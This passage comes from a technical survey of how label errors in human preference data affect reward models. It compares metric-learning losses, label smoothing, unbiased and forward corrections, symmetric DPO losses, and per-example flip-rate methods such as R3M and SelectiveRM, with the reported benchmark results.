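In a third data set, HelpSteer2-Preference, the answer depends on how the labels are prepared. The raw preferences had a moderate weighted kappa of 0.49. Keeping the three most similar labels and dropping tasks with a wide spread raised it to 0.84, and dropping near-ties raised it to 0.88. The corresponding figure for helpfulness ratings was 0.79. Wang and colleagues describe the final preferences as more reliable, but dropping near-ties removes the pairs that annotators have the most trouble agreeing on. Before that step, the preferences had only a small advantage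 over the ratings.

Wang and colleagues' design also makes the two kinds of label hard to separate. Annotators rated both replies before comparing them, and the difference in ratings correlates with the preference at 0.90. Some annotators may have derived their preference from the ratings they had just given. But in early experiments, Bradley-Terry models trained on preferences computed by subtracting the ratings performed poorly, which suggests that people notice something extra when they compare replies.

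Comparisons may capture finer differences than single labels without being more reliable. A preference between two equally rated replies is information if other annotators share it and noise otherwise. Wang and colleagues forced annotators to choose so that they would look closely, but forced choices produce both shared preferences and noise.

Presentation order had at most a small effect on these annotators. They preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The helpfulness ratings favoured the second reply by a similar margin, 39.3% to 33.9%. The second replies may have been better, or the order may have influenced the ratings too.

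### Language models as judges

Comparing replies seems to help language models judge them in some settings. Jian and colleagues tested PaTaRM on RewardBench, where the 8-billion-parameter version scored 84.3 when it rated each reply separately and 87.0 when it saw both replies together. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 87.2 and 89.7. Both versions did better when comparing, even though they had been trained only to rate single replies. Part of the gain could come from ties, which are more likely when a model gives scores on a coarse scale.

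Wang and colleagues found the opposite with models trained for each task. A model that read both replies and named the better one scored 90.0 on RewardBench. Two models that score one reply at a time did better, with 91.5 for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 93.0 for the regression model. Pairwise models that also wrote out their reasons scored 88.1 or below. Wang and colleagues suspect that judging a pair is harder because the model must assess both replies and then compare them. But the pairwise models also produced text where the others produced a number, so the output format may explain the gap equally well.

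The order in which two replies appear affects some language models' judgments far more than it affected the human annotators'. Wang and colleagues cite a position bias of 25% to 75% for early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. Because these errors are systematic, a reward model trained on such judgments could learn them if stronger systems' replies usually came second. Showing each pair in both orders removes the link between position and label. When Wang and colleagues did this in their pairwise judge's training data, its score rose from 86.8 to 88.1.

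## Do metric-learning losses tolerate wrong labels?

Metric learning trains a network to turn each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The loss depends on the distances between embeddings, and training moves examples with the same label closer together and those with different labels further apart. Image search and face recognition use this method because it can compare examples from classes absent from the training data. A reward model could also use it, by scoring a reply on how close its embedding is to those of replies that people liked.

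Metric-learning losses offer another test of the claim that relative objectives cope better with wrong labels, because some compare each distance with a fixed threshold while others compare two distances with each other. In theory, both kinds tolerate a high rate of random errors. In experiments, the relative losses were more robust on one data set and about equally robust on two others. How developers chose the examples to compare also made a large difference.

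### A fixed threshold or a relative one

Le and Odobez (2018), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Deep Embedding Losses Under Label Noise*, analyse one loss of each kind. They place all embeddings on a sphere of radius 1, so the distance $d$ between two examples lies between 0 and 2. The marginal loss for a pair is

$$L = [(d_{ij} - \beta)\,t_{ij} + \alpha]_+,$$

where $t_{ij}$ is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ, $\beta$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ is a margin. The brackets with a plus sign, known as a hinge, replace negative values with zero. At the settings in the paper, $\beta = 1.4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, a same-label pair has no loss once its distance is below 1.2, and a different-label pair has none once its distance is above 1.6.

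The triplet loss involves three examples: an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ with the same label and a negative $n$ with a different one. It is

$$L = [d_{ap} - d_{an} + \alpha]_+,$$

which is zero once the negative lies at least 0.2 further from the anchor than the positive does. If the positive is at distance 0.5 and the negative at 0.8, the triplet loss is zero. The marginal loss for the anchor and the negative is 0.8, because they are still far below the required distance of 1.6.

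### From wrong labels to wrong pairs

Both losses use labels only to decide whether two examples belong together, so what matters is how often that decision is wrong. Suppose there are $K$ classes, and each label is wrong with probability $p$ and then equally likely to be any of the other classes. Two examples of the same class still have matching labels if both labels are right, or if both are wrong in the same way. The chance that they appear to differ is therefore

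$$q_+ = 1 - \left[(1-p)^2 + \frac{p^2}{K-1}\right].$$

With ten classes and 20% wrong labels, this is $1 - (0.64 + 0.004)$, or about 36%. Two examples of different classes appear to match if one takes the other's label by mistake, or if both take the same third label:

$$q_- = \frac{2p(1-p)}{K-1} + \frac{(K-2)\,p^2}{(K-1)^2},$$

which is $0.036 + 0.004$, or about 4%. Different-class pairs are far more numerous, however. If the classes are equally large, nine random pairs in ten are of different classes, and their 4% is enough to make 36% of the pairs with matching labels wrong. With only two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable, 32% of both kinds of pair would be wrong.

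Outright reversals are less common among triplets. With ten classes and randomly chosen triplets, about 63% have the right order and only 2.5% have the reverse, where the anchor truly shares a class with the negative but not with the positive. In the remaining 35%, the anchor shares a class with both of the other examples or with neither, so their order is arbitrary, like that of the uninformative pairs in the earlier AUC example.

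### What the guarantees cover

Le and Odobez first prove a guarantee for the triplet loss without its hinge. The loss is then a constant plus $d_{ap} - d_{an}$, so a wrong pair label simply reverses the sign of a distance. They assume that training matches each same-label pair with one different-label pair. In a data set with ten equal classes, each different-label pair then comes up about a ninth as often as each same-label pair. At 20% label noise, a truly same-class pair at distance $d$ contributes on average

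$$0.644\,d - 0.356 \times \frac{d}{9} = 0.605\,d,$$

whereas with clean labels it would contribute $d$. A different-class pair contributes $-0.960\,d/9 + 0.040\,d = -0.067\,d$, which is again 0.605 times its clean value of $-d/9$. Noise shrinks the whole loss by the same factor, so the best model stays the same.

In general the factor is $(1 - Kp/(K-1))^2$, which stays above zero for any error rate $p$ below $(K-1)/K$ (90% for ten classes, 50% for two). Le and Odobez use a slightly rougher weight for different-class pairs, which makes the two factors unequal. Their proof therefore also requires that no model bring same-class pairs closer together, or push different-class pairs farther apart, than the best clean model does.

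The same argument applies to the marginal loss without its hinge. Each same-label pair then subtracts the threshold $\beta$ and each different-label pair adds it back, so the threshold cancels and the two losses become equivalent. The fixed threshold alone therefore does not make the marginal loss less robust.

Putting the hinge back weakens both guarantees. For the triplet loss, it removes triplets that are already in order, so nearby negatives have more influence than distant ones. If $\eta$ is the largest factor by which training over-represents such negatives, and there are many classes, the loss tolerates label noise up to about

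$$p < 1 - \sqrt{1 - 1/\eta}.$$

The limit falls from nearly 100% with no over-representation ($\eta = 1$) to 50% at $\eta = 4/3$ and 29% at $\eta = 2$. Nobody can calculate $\eta$ in practice, so the formula shows the direction of the effect but can't be used to check whether a particular data set is within the limit.

Le and Odobez obtain only a local guarantee for the marginal loss. A good solution on clean labels remains better than its close neighbours on noisy ones, but a distant solution could be better still, so training has to start near a good solution. The guarantee also needs an extra condition, which they argue is plausible but could not prove. Part of the contrast between the losses comes from the analysis itself, which treats the hinge as removing pairs completely from the marginal loss but only reducing their weight in the triplet loss.

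### Why hard negatives gather wrong labels

Most triplets soon have zero loss, so developers often look for hard ones, in which the negative is close to the anchor. This speeds up learning when the labels are right, but if some are wrong, the closest "negative" may well be a mislabeled member of the anchor's own class.

With ten classes and 20% noise again, each of 50 examples labelled differently from a correctly labelled anchor has a 2.2% chance of truly belonging to the anchor's class. Choosing a negative at random from the 50 would therefore be wrong about one time in 45. But there is a 68% chance that at least one of the 50 belongs to the anchor's class, and a good network would place it closer to the anchor than the true negatives. Always choosing the nearest example as the negative could therefore be wrong about two-thirds of the time. The problem gets worse as the network improves,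 because it places the mislabelled examples more accurately.

In an experiment in *Low-Rank Robust Online Distance/Similarity Learning based on the Rescaled Hinge Loss* (2020), most of the wrong labels in the selected triplets were on the negatives. Of 282 triplets with at least one wrong label, the negative was mislabeled in 249, the anchor in 38 and the positive in 23 (some had more than one error). With random selection, errors would on average be equally common in all three positions.

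Le and Odobez still advise developers to be most careful with same-label pairs. Training uses every pair wrongly labeled as matching, but it may never select a pair wrongly labeled as different.

### Tests on products, birds and flowers

Le and Odobez tested the losses on the image collections Stanford Online Products, CUB-200 (bird species) and Oxford Flowers. They measured how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class. They compared each network with one trained only on the correctly labelled images (for example, 70% of the images at 30% noise) to separate the harm done by wrong labels from the effect of having fewer correct ones.

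The triplet loss was tested with two ways of choosing negatives. One picked at random among the negatives that produced a nonzero loss, and the other picked the hardest negative that was further from the anchor than the positive. Picking the hardest negative gave slightly better results with clean labels but worse ones with noisy labels on all three collections. On Stanford Online Products, the network trained this way did much worse than the same network trained on clean labels once more than 30% of labels were wrong, while the one trained with random selection still performed fairly well beyond 50%.

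The marginal loss deteriorated much faster than either version of the triplet loss on Stanford Online Products. On CUB-200, it was roughly as robust as the triplet loss with random selection, though its sharp decline began at about 50% noise rather than 60%. On Oxford Flowers, the two were equally robust compared with their performance on clean data.

Le and Odobez attribute the difference to pretraining. For the bird and flower collections, they started from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so training with the marginal loss may have begun close enough to a good solution for the local guarantee to apply. The explanation fits the theory, but they didn't train on the same collection with and without pretraining. The collections also differ in other ways, including class size and number. Stanford Online Products has more than 11,000 classes with about five images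 each, while CUB-200 has 200 classes with about 59 each.

### Are distances safer than class labels?

The evidence is mixed on whether metric learning resists noise better than ordinary classification, although the guarantees might suggest that it does. In *Noise-Resistant Deep Metric Learning with Probabilistic Instance Filtering*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021) compared losses on pairs of examples with losses that use proxies. A proxy is a learned point that stands for a class or part of one, and each example is compared with the proxies instead of with other examples. The table shows the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour was of the right class. All test images came from classes absent from training.

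| Data set | Loss | 10% wrong labels | 20% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Pairs (memory contrastive) | 76.0 | 75.1 | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| Cars | Proxies (SoftTriple) | 82.5 | 79.6 | 67.1 | 58.0 |
| CUB-200 | Pairs (memory contrastive) | 61.7 | 61.9 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| CUB-200 | Proxies (SoftTriple) | 63.7 | 60.1 | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| Online Products | Pairs (memory contrastive) | 82.2 | 80.3 | 71.2 | 58.7 |
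| Online Products | Proxies (SoftTriple) | 74.2 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 63.1 |

On the car and bird datasets, performance with the pair-based loss collapsed between 20% and 50% noise, while performance with the proxy-based loss declined more gradually. Liu and colleagues explain that when half the labels are wrong, only a quarter of pairs have two correct labels. With a proxy, a wrong label affects only that example's comparisons. This doesn't explain the results on Online Products, where the pair-based loss performed better until 70% noise.

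*An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favourable to metric learning for InfoNCE, a widely used contrastive loss. For each anchor, InfoNCE rewards similarity to a same-label example relative to similarity to many randomly drawn examples. With a single random example, it reduces to the logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model, applied to similarities instead of scores. The random examples are drawn without using labels, so label noise affects only the same-label pairs.

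Cui and colleagues prove that when classes are equal and noise is uniform, the noisy loss is the clean loss times $(1 - Kp/(K-1))^2$, the same factor as above, plus a term that depends on unrelated pairs. For InfoNCE, as for the logistic ranking loss, this extra term varies with the model, so noise may change which model is best. To correct this, they propose SymNCE, which adds a second loss that makes the term constant in the limit of infinitely many comparison examples.

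On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, accuracy with cross-entropy fell from 64.4% with clean labels to 37.3% with 40% wrong labels. Accuracy fell less with the contrastive losses, from 68.1% to 53.0% with the standard one and from 70.3% to 55.7% with SymNCE. Both also beat cross-entropy on Clothing1M, a dataset in which about 40% of the original labels are wrong. Accuracy there was 53.5% with cross-entropy, 62.5% with the standard contrastive loss and 65.2% with SymNCE. But on CIFAR-10 at 60% noise, the standard contrastive loss did worse than cross-entropy, with 61.8% accuracy compared with 72.0%.

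Some of the advantage may come from how Cui and colleagues turned embeddings into predictions. After contrastive training, they fitted only a linear classifier to the noisy labels, for 30 passes, whereas cross-entropy training fitted the whole network to them, for 300 passes on the CIFAR data. The linear classifier had much less capacity to memorise individual wrong labels. A variant of cross-entropy designed for label noise also reached 52.8% on CIFAR-100 at 40% noise, almost the same as the standard contrastive loss.

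### Filtering and reusing suspect examples

Developers can also look for wrong labels during training. Liu and colleagues' PRISM method compares each example with the average embedding of every class and leaves it out if it fits its labelled class poorly. On CUB-200 with 50% label noise, the best version of PRISM raised the pair-based loss's score from 42.0% to 63.6%.

The network may discard correct but unusual examples and then become ever more confident in the rest. *Enhancing Sample Utilization in Noise-robust Deep Metric Learning with Subgroup-based Positive-pair Selection* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRISM's test performance dropped late in training for this reason. The paper's method keeps the suspect examples without using their labels. It groups them with similar examples and builds new positive pairs within the groups. On a cars dataset with 50% wrong labels, the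 pair-based loss scored 46.9% alone, 72.9% with PRISM and 76.3% with the new method.

The choice of loss made an even larger difference in the same tests. Without any filter, one recent loss, Contextual, fell from 88.2% at 10% noise to 17.0% at 50%, while another, Roadmap, fell only from 82.7% to 74.1%. Roadmap directly optimises the ranking of search results and also limits how similar negatives may be. Yu and colleagues suggest that this limit protects it. If so, an absolute limit made a ranking loss more robust. *Adaptive Hierarchical Similarity Metric Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) instead attributes the weakness to treating similarity as either same or different, with no degrees between.

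### Reward models trained on distances

No published study appears to have trained a reward model for text with a triplet or contrastive loss on embeddings while varying the rate of label errors. *Contrastive Learning of Preferences with a Contextual InfoNCE Loss* (2024) trained a preference model on triplets but did not vary label noise. The model scored 67.2% with random negatives and 66.6% with the hardest negatives.

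The image results may not carry over to preference data. A natural triplet would use the prompt as the anchor, the preferred reply as the positive and the rejected reply as the negative. A wrong label would swap the two replies, so a 20% error rate would reverse 20% of the triplets, compared with 2.5% in the ten-class example.

The closest test of a contrastive reward model under noise used simulated robots. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) started with 100 to 500 human comparisons per task, each between two short stretches of behaviour. They put all the preferred stretches in one set and all the rejected ones in another, discarding the pairings. In each round of training, they split both sets at random into halves and computed one embedding for each half. The loss pulled embeddings from the same set together and pushed embeddings from different sets apart.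 The reward for new behaviour was its similarity to the embedding of the whole preferred set.

They then flipped some of the preferences and trained the simulated robots on the resulting rewards. These are the average normalised scores over the six main tasks:

| Flipped preferences | Bradley-Terry reward model | Contrastive reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 77.7 |
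| 40% | 61.2 | 70.7 |

The contrastive model's performance stayed steady up to 20% noise, while the Bradley-Terry model's fell by about ten points. Results on individual tasks varied widely between runs, and the Bradley-Terry model did better in eight of the 24 combinations of task and noise level.

Much of the benefit seems to come from averaging over many examples, because a few mislabelled stretches of behaviour hardly move the embedding of a large set. Rajaram and colleagues also tried contrasting single stretches instead of sets and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the embeddings. With these changes, the average lead over the ordinary Bradley-Terry model on four tasks fell from 13 points to 5 at 20% noise, but only from 15 to 11 at 40%. Averaging works when good behaviour looks much the same each time, as it does for a robot learning to walk. Good replies to different prompts may have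 too little in common for one embedding to represent them.

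## Can the training loss be corrected for label errors?

A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can change the loss so that the errors cancel out on average. But the corrected loss varies more from one label to the next, and it rewards memorisation more than the ordinary loss does. In practice, the error rate also differs between examples and generally can't be estimated from the noisy labels alone. The largest reported gains come from methods that estimate a rate for each example, but most of the evidence for these methods uses errors that researchers added with a program.

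### One pair under five losses

Suppose everyone prefers reply A to reply B, but annotators record the wrong winner 20% of the time. A reward model scores reply A two points above reply B. Its Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(2) = 0.127$ when the label is correct and $-\log\sigma(-2) = 2.127$ when the label is wrong. Over many noisy labels, the loss averages 0.527, about four times its value with correct labels.

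The table compares this loss with four alternatives at the same score gap. The last two columns give the gap that minimises each loss with unlimited noisy labels. With clean labels, the Bradley-Terry loss would be lowest at an infinite gap if everyone preferred A, and at a gap of 1.39 if 80% did.

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Average | Best gap, all prefer A | Best gap, 80% prefer A |
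|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.527 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| Smoothed by 0.2 | 0.527 | 1.727 | 0.767 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Unbiased correction | −0.540 | 2.794 | 0.127 | infinite | 1.39 |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.272 | infinite | infinite |
| Forward correction | 0.317 | 1.304 | 0.514 | infinite | 1.39 |

### Uniform label smoothing

Label smoothing moves both hard targets inwards by the same amount for every example, say from 1 and 0 to 0.8 and 0.2. Let $z$ be the score gap in favour of the recorded winner, and let $L(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$. The smoothed loss is

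$$(1-\alpha)\,L(z) + \alpha\,L(-z).$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell with applying label smoothing to DPO, under the name conservative DPO. Smoothing settings are easy to misread because papers define them differently. The standard formula, used in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021), mixes the label with an even spread over all classes, so with two classes a setting of 0.4 there is the same as $\alpha = 0.2$ here.

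Smoothing shrinks the gap further instead of undoing the flips. In the example, 80% of the noisy labels favour A. Smoothing by 0.2 lowers the average target for A to $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, which reduces the gap that minimizes the loss from 1.39 to $\log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75$. The flips and the smoothing each multiply the average target's distance from one half by 0.6. Neither changes the sign of the gap, so a flexible model with enough data still ranks A first.

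Smoothing gives the reward gap a finite target. A network that memorises a wrong label under the unsmoothed Bradley-Terry loss can keep widening the gap in the wrong direction, whereas with smoothing at $\alpha = 0.2$ the loss for that label is lowest at a gap of 1.39. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, describe the choice of $\alpha$ as a trade-off between bias and variance. With no smoothing, the gradient from a single label is right on average but varies a lot. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it doesn't vary and carries no information about which reply won. If a share $q$ of people prefer the first reply, the gradient has the smallest expected squared error at $\alpha = 2q(1-q)$, which is 0.32 for an 80% preference and 0.095 for a 95% one. A single setting for the whole data set is therefore too strong for clear pairs or too weak for close ones.

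Older work on classification reports that label smoothing can help or harm. According to *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022), Lukasik and colleagues argued in 2020 that smoothing counteracts label noise in two ways. It partly corrects the labels, because a mislabelled example now gives some weight to its true class, and it keeps the model's weights small. Wei and colleagues replied in *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) that smoothing blurs the estimated probabilities too much when the noise rate is high. The arithmetic above supports this, since if annotators flipped 40% of labels, a model smoothed by 0.2 would give a unanimous preference a probability of only 0.56. Wei and colleagues found that negative smoothing, which sets $\alpha$ below zero and so pushes the targets past 0 and 1, does better as the noise rate rises.

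### An unbiased loss for a known flip rate

The unbiased correction is a form of negative smoothing. The aim is a loss $\hat L$ whose average over noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the clean label, whatever the score gap. If the flip rate is $\varepsilon$, this requires

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat L(z) + \varepsilon\,\hat L(-z) = L(z)$$

and the same equation with $z$ and $-z$ exchanged. Solving the two equations gives the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues use in robust DPO:

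$$\hat L(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(z) - \varepsilon\,L(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

For the logistic loss, $L(-z) = L(z) + z$, so the formula simplifies to

$$\hat L(z) = L(z) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z.$$

At a flip rate of 20%, the correction subtracts a third of the gap from the loss on a correct label and adds it to the loss on a flipped one. In the example, the correct label's loss becomes $0.127 - 0.667 = -0.540$ and the flipped label's becomes $2.127 + 0.667 = 2.794$. The average is $0.8 \times (-0.540) + 0.2 \times 2.794 = 0.127$, which is the clean loss. The corrected loss also recovers the right gap for an 80% preference, which a symmetric loss does not.

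The correction makes training noisier. In the example, the standard deviation of the loss across labels rises from 0.80 to 1.33. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a matching bound for a simplified language model whose scores are linear in $d$ fixed features. With $n$ comparisons, its error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Label flips therefore multiply the number of comparisons needed by 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and by 25 at 40%, the same factors as for AUC.

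Negative losses are a more serious danger for a large network. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient fades as the gap grows. The corrected loss has no lower limit, and at a 20% flip rate its gradient never shrinks below one third. At that rate, a network that scored every recorded winner 30 points above the loser, including the mislabelled ones, would reach a training loss of −10 on every pair. Label errors cancel only if the same gap receives both correct and flipped labels, and a network that has memorised its labels can give each one its own gap. Early stopping or a limit on the scores therefore matters more with the corrected loss than with the Bradley-Terry loss.

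The assumed flip rate also has to be right, and overestimates do more harm than underestimates. If a share $q$ of the recorded labels favour A and the developer assumes a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the corrected loss trains the model towards a probability of $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Suppose everyone prefers A but annotators err 20% of the time, so 80% of labels favour A. Assuming a 10% flip rate gives a target of 0.875, which is too cautious but in the right direction. If annotators instead make no mistakes and 80% of people prefer A, assuming 20% gives a target of 1, which trains the model to be certain of A even though a fifth of people disagree. If 90% prefer A, the same assumption gives a target of 1.17, which no probability can reach, and the loss falls without limit as the model scores A further above the alternative. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known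 in their proofs and choose it by cross-validation in practice.

### Symmetric losses for preferences

A symmetric loss can be used without knowing the flip rate, because uniform flips only rescale and shift its average. Nishimori and colleagues replace the logistic loss in DPO with symmetric losses and call the result symmetric preference optimisation. They mainly use the sigmoid loss and the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line between two flat parts. The drawback is that the sigmoid loss makes the best gap infinite even for an 80% preference (last column of the first table), so the gaps show which reply is preferred but not how strongly.

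The first test used pairs of handwritten digits, with each digit's value as its reward. A network trained for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs and was then tested on picking the larger of two new digits. With the logistic loss, accuracy fell from 89.8% without flipped labels to 73.9% with 20% flipped and 58.3% with 40% flipped. With the ramp loss, it fell from 92.2% to 86.8% and 70.8% at the same flip rates. The unhinged loss is also symmetric, but it reached only 77.7% even without flips, so symmetry alone doesn't make a loss a good choice.

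In the second test, Nishimori and colleagues compared the remedies on language models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for one pass over 20,000 comparisons from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, a collection of replies that GPT-4 graded. They gave the unbiased correction the true rate of added label flips. The figures are win rates, the percentage of test prompts on which GPT-4o-mini found the model's reply more helpful than a reference reply.

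| Loss | HH-RLHF, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| Smoothed | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| Unbiased correction | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

Neither smoothing nor the unbiased correction helped. One likely reason is that uniform flips shrink the score gaps between replies without changing their order, so the correction could only restore the sizes of the gaps. Models also memorise little in a single pass over the data, so smoothing had little memorisation to prevent. These results disagree with those of Chowdhury and colleagues, who reported that robust DPO worked better with flipped labels than ordinary DPO and smoothing did, on film-review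 sentiment and on HH-RLHF.

The sigmoid loss did better at every noise level, but the added flips don't explain all of its lead. On UltraFeedback it led ordinary DPO by 3.0 points with no added flips, and by 5.2 points with 20% or 40%. The initial lead could come from errors already in the data or from an advantage of the loss unrelated to label errors. Nishimori and colleagues generated the replies ten times, which doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Their guarantee assumes that every pair has the same flip rate, but they note that real annotators probably err more often when the replies are similar.

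### Error rates that differ by example

Using one flip rate for the whole data set can distort the training targets when the true rate varies between pairs. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with a flip rate of zero, and half are hard, with a flip rate of 40%. The average is 20%. If every true preference is unanimous, the correct target is 1 for every pair. Correcting for 20% gives the hard pairs a target of 0.67, which is still too low, and the easy pairs a target of 1.33, where the loss has no minimum. The correction therefore pushes hardest on the easy pairs, whose labels were already correct.

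Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow each pair its own error. Their method, R3M, adds an offset $\delta_i$ to the score gap of pair $i$, so that the probability of the recorded label becomes $\sigma(r_w - r_l + \delta_i)$. A large offset can explain a wrong label without any change to the scores. A penalty of $\lambda\,|\delta_i|$ keeps most offsets at zero. For fixed scores, the best offset is

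$$\delta_i = \max\{\log(1/\lambda - 1) - (r_w - r_l),\; 0\}.$$

Whenever the offset is above zero, the gradient on the pair equals $\lambda$, so the method in effect caps the gradient from any one label. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the flipped label in the running example would receive an offset of 1.15 and a gradient of 0.70, compared with 0.88 under Bradley-Terry. This is a mild remedy, since a wrong label still pushes the rewards in the wrong direction with a constant gradient. The theorem behind the method bounds the squared error in the rewards, but the bound contains a term proportional to the fraction of labels that are wrong. That term vanishes only if wrong labels become rarer as the dataset grows, and it doesn't shrink if the error rate stays at 20%.

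R3M nevertheless raised the average return on three simulated robots in 26 of 27 combinations of robot, type of error and amount of error. For one robot under the strongest boundary-consistent noise, the return rose from 36% to 65% of what training on the true reward achieved. R3M helped much less when the program reversed the clearest pairs, the opposite of boundary-consistent noise. With the most reversals of that kind, returns rose from 8–21% to 16–26%, so neither method worked well. The researchers chose settings by the true return, which favours R3M somewhat because it has an extra setting to tune.

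Bukharin and colleagues also applied the method to Llama 2, using existing human comparisons without added errors. Llama 2's win rate against its starting version rose from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. Each win rate comes from 800 prompts and has a standard error of nearly two percentage points. The method flagged 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs, but those shares depend on the penalty, so they aren't estimates of the error rate.

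### Flipping-aware preference optimisation

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, predict the flip rate of each pair from its features. These are the lengths of the two replies, how probable the language model finds them, and the scores it implicitly gives them. A logistic model turns the features into a rate $\varepsilon(x)$, and training alternates between this model and the language model. The loss uses forward correction, which works out how likely the recorded label is once flips are taken into account. If $p$ is the model's probability that the recorded winner is truly better, the loss is

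$$-\log\left[(1-\varepsilon(x))\,p + \varepsilon(x)\,(1-p)\right].$$

At a flip rate of 20%, this loss lies between 0.22 and 1.61, so it can't become negative, as the unbiased correction can. Its gradient on the flipped label in the running example is 0.23, compared with 0.88 for Bradley-Terry and 1.21 for the unbiased correction. If the estimated flip rate is one half, the gradient is zero and the pair has no effect on training. Above one half, the gradient reverses, and training treats the recorded loser as the winner.

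To test the method, Xu and colleagues built a second logistic model of flips, adjusted it so that a chosen share of the pairs had a flip probability above 0.8, and flipped those pairs. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback with these flips ordered clean test pairs correctly.

| Loss | 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
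| Smoothed | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 |
| Unbiased correction, one rate | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Flipping-aware | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

With 40% of labels reversed, ordinary DPO was close to chance and the single-rate correction was slightly below it, while the flipping-aware loss dropped only about two points. On a second data set, where the better reply is easier to spot, the flipping-aware loss scored 98.8% and ordinary DPO 58.6%.

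This recovery is possible because the flips followed a simple rule. The fitted model had the same logistic form as the simulation and received the reply lengths as input, and its estimates correlated at 0.94 with the true flip probabilities. Human errors are unlikely to be so regular. When Xu and colleagues added no flips, the method still improved accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate of the generated replies stayed about the same (67.0% and 66.9%).

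A related method, *RE-PO*, estimates the probability that each label is correct and weights the label by that probability. If annotators are right 80% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the correct label in the running example a 97% chance of being right and the flipped one a 35% chance. The estimate depends on the model's current scores, so correct labels on rare patterns would get a low weight while the model disagreed with them.

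### Why noisy labels don't reveal their own flip rates

Errors and genuine ambiguity can produce the same labels. If 68% of labels favour A, the true preference may be 80% with a flip rate of 20%, 68% with no errors, or unanimous with a flip rate of 32%. The correct score gaps would be 1.39, 0.75 and infinity respectively, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not show which is right. In statistical terms, the flip rate is not identifiable. Any method that estimates it must add an assumption, for example that the rate is constant, that it depends on a few features, or that similar outputs share the same true label.

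Xu and colleagues prove that the loss in flipping-aware training recovers the true preferences if the flip rates are correct, and that the estimated flip rates converge if the preferences are correct. Each proof assumes the other's conclusion, so training has to start with a warm-up phase in which the model learns enough from the noisy labels to get the flip rates roughly right. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was between 97% and 99% with the warm-up and between 77% and 85% without it.

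Estimates of a single average rate also depend on assumptions. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels a classifier rates as unlikely, on five public collections in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. The HH-RLHF figure is well above the earlier studies' range of under 1% to 25%. They seem to have run the tool on each reply in a comparison as a separate example marked good or bad. That label depends partly on the other reply, which wasn't part of the classifier's input, so many of the flagged labels may be correct.

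### Leaving out suspect labels

The same paper proposes SelectiveRM, which relies on the assumption that similar outputs deserve similar labels. In each training step, the method pairs labelled examples with the model's predictions. A pair gets a high penalty if the two outputs have distant embeddings or if the label and the prediction disagree. The method has to pair only a fixed share of the data, and it does so in the way that minimizes the total penalty. Labels that contradict the predictions for similar outputs incur the highest penalties, so they tend to drop out of the loss. The method needs no trusted labels, but the best share to keep was roughly one minus the noise rate, so the developer still needs some idea of the average noise rate.

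Pan and colleagues tested the method on single labels with simulated errors. They measured R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. R-squared rose from 0.087 with ordinary training to 0.308 on HelpSteer, and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Most of the gain came from dropping labels that the model disagrees with, since R-squared on HelpSteer was still 0.279 when the researchers left the embeddings out of the pairing cost. Their theoretical bound covers only the examples that the method keeps, so it doesn't limit the error on unusual outputs that were dropped. They also warn that the method may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern.

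### CleanRM and a small set of trusted labels

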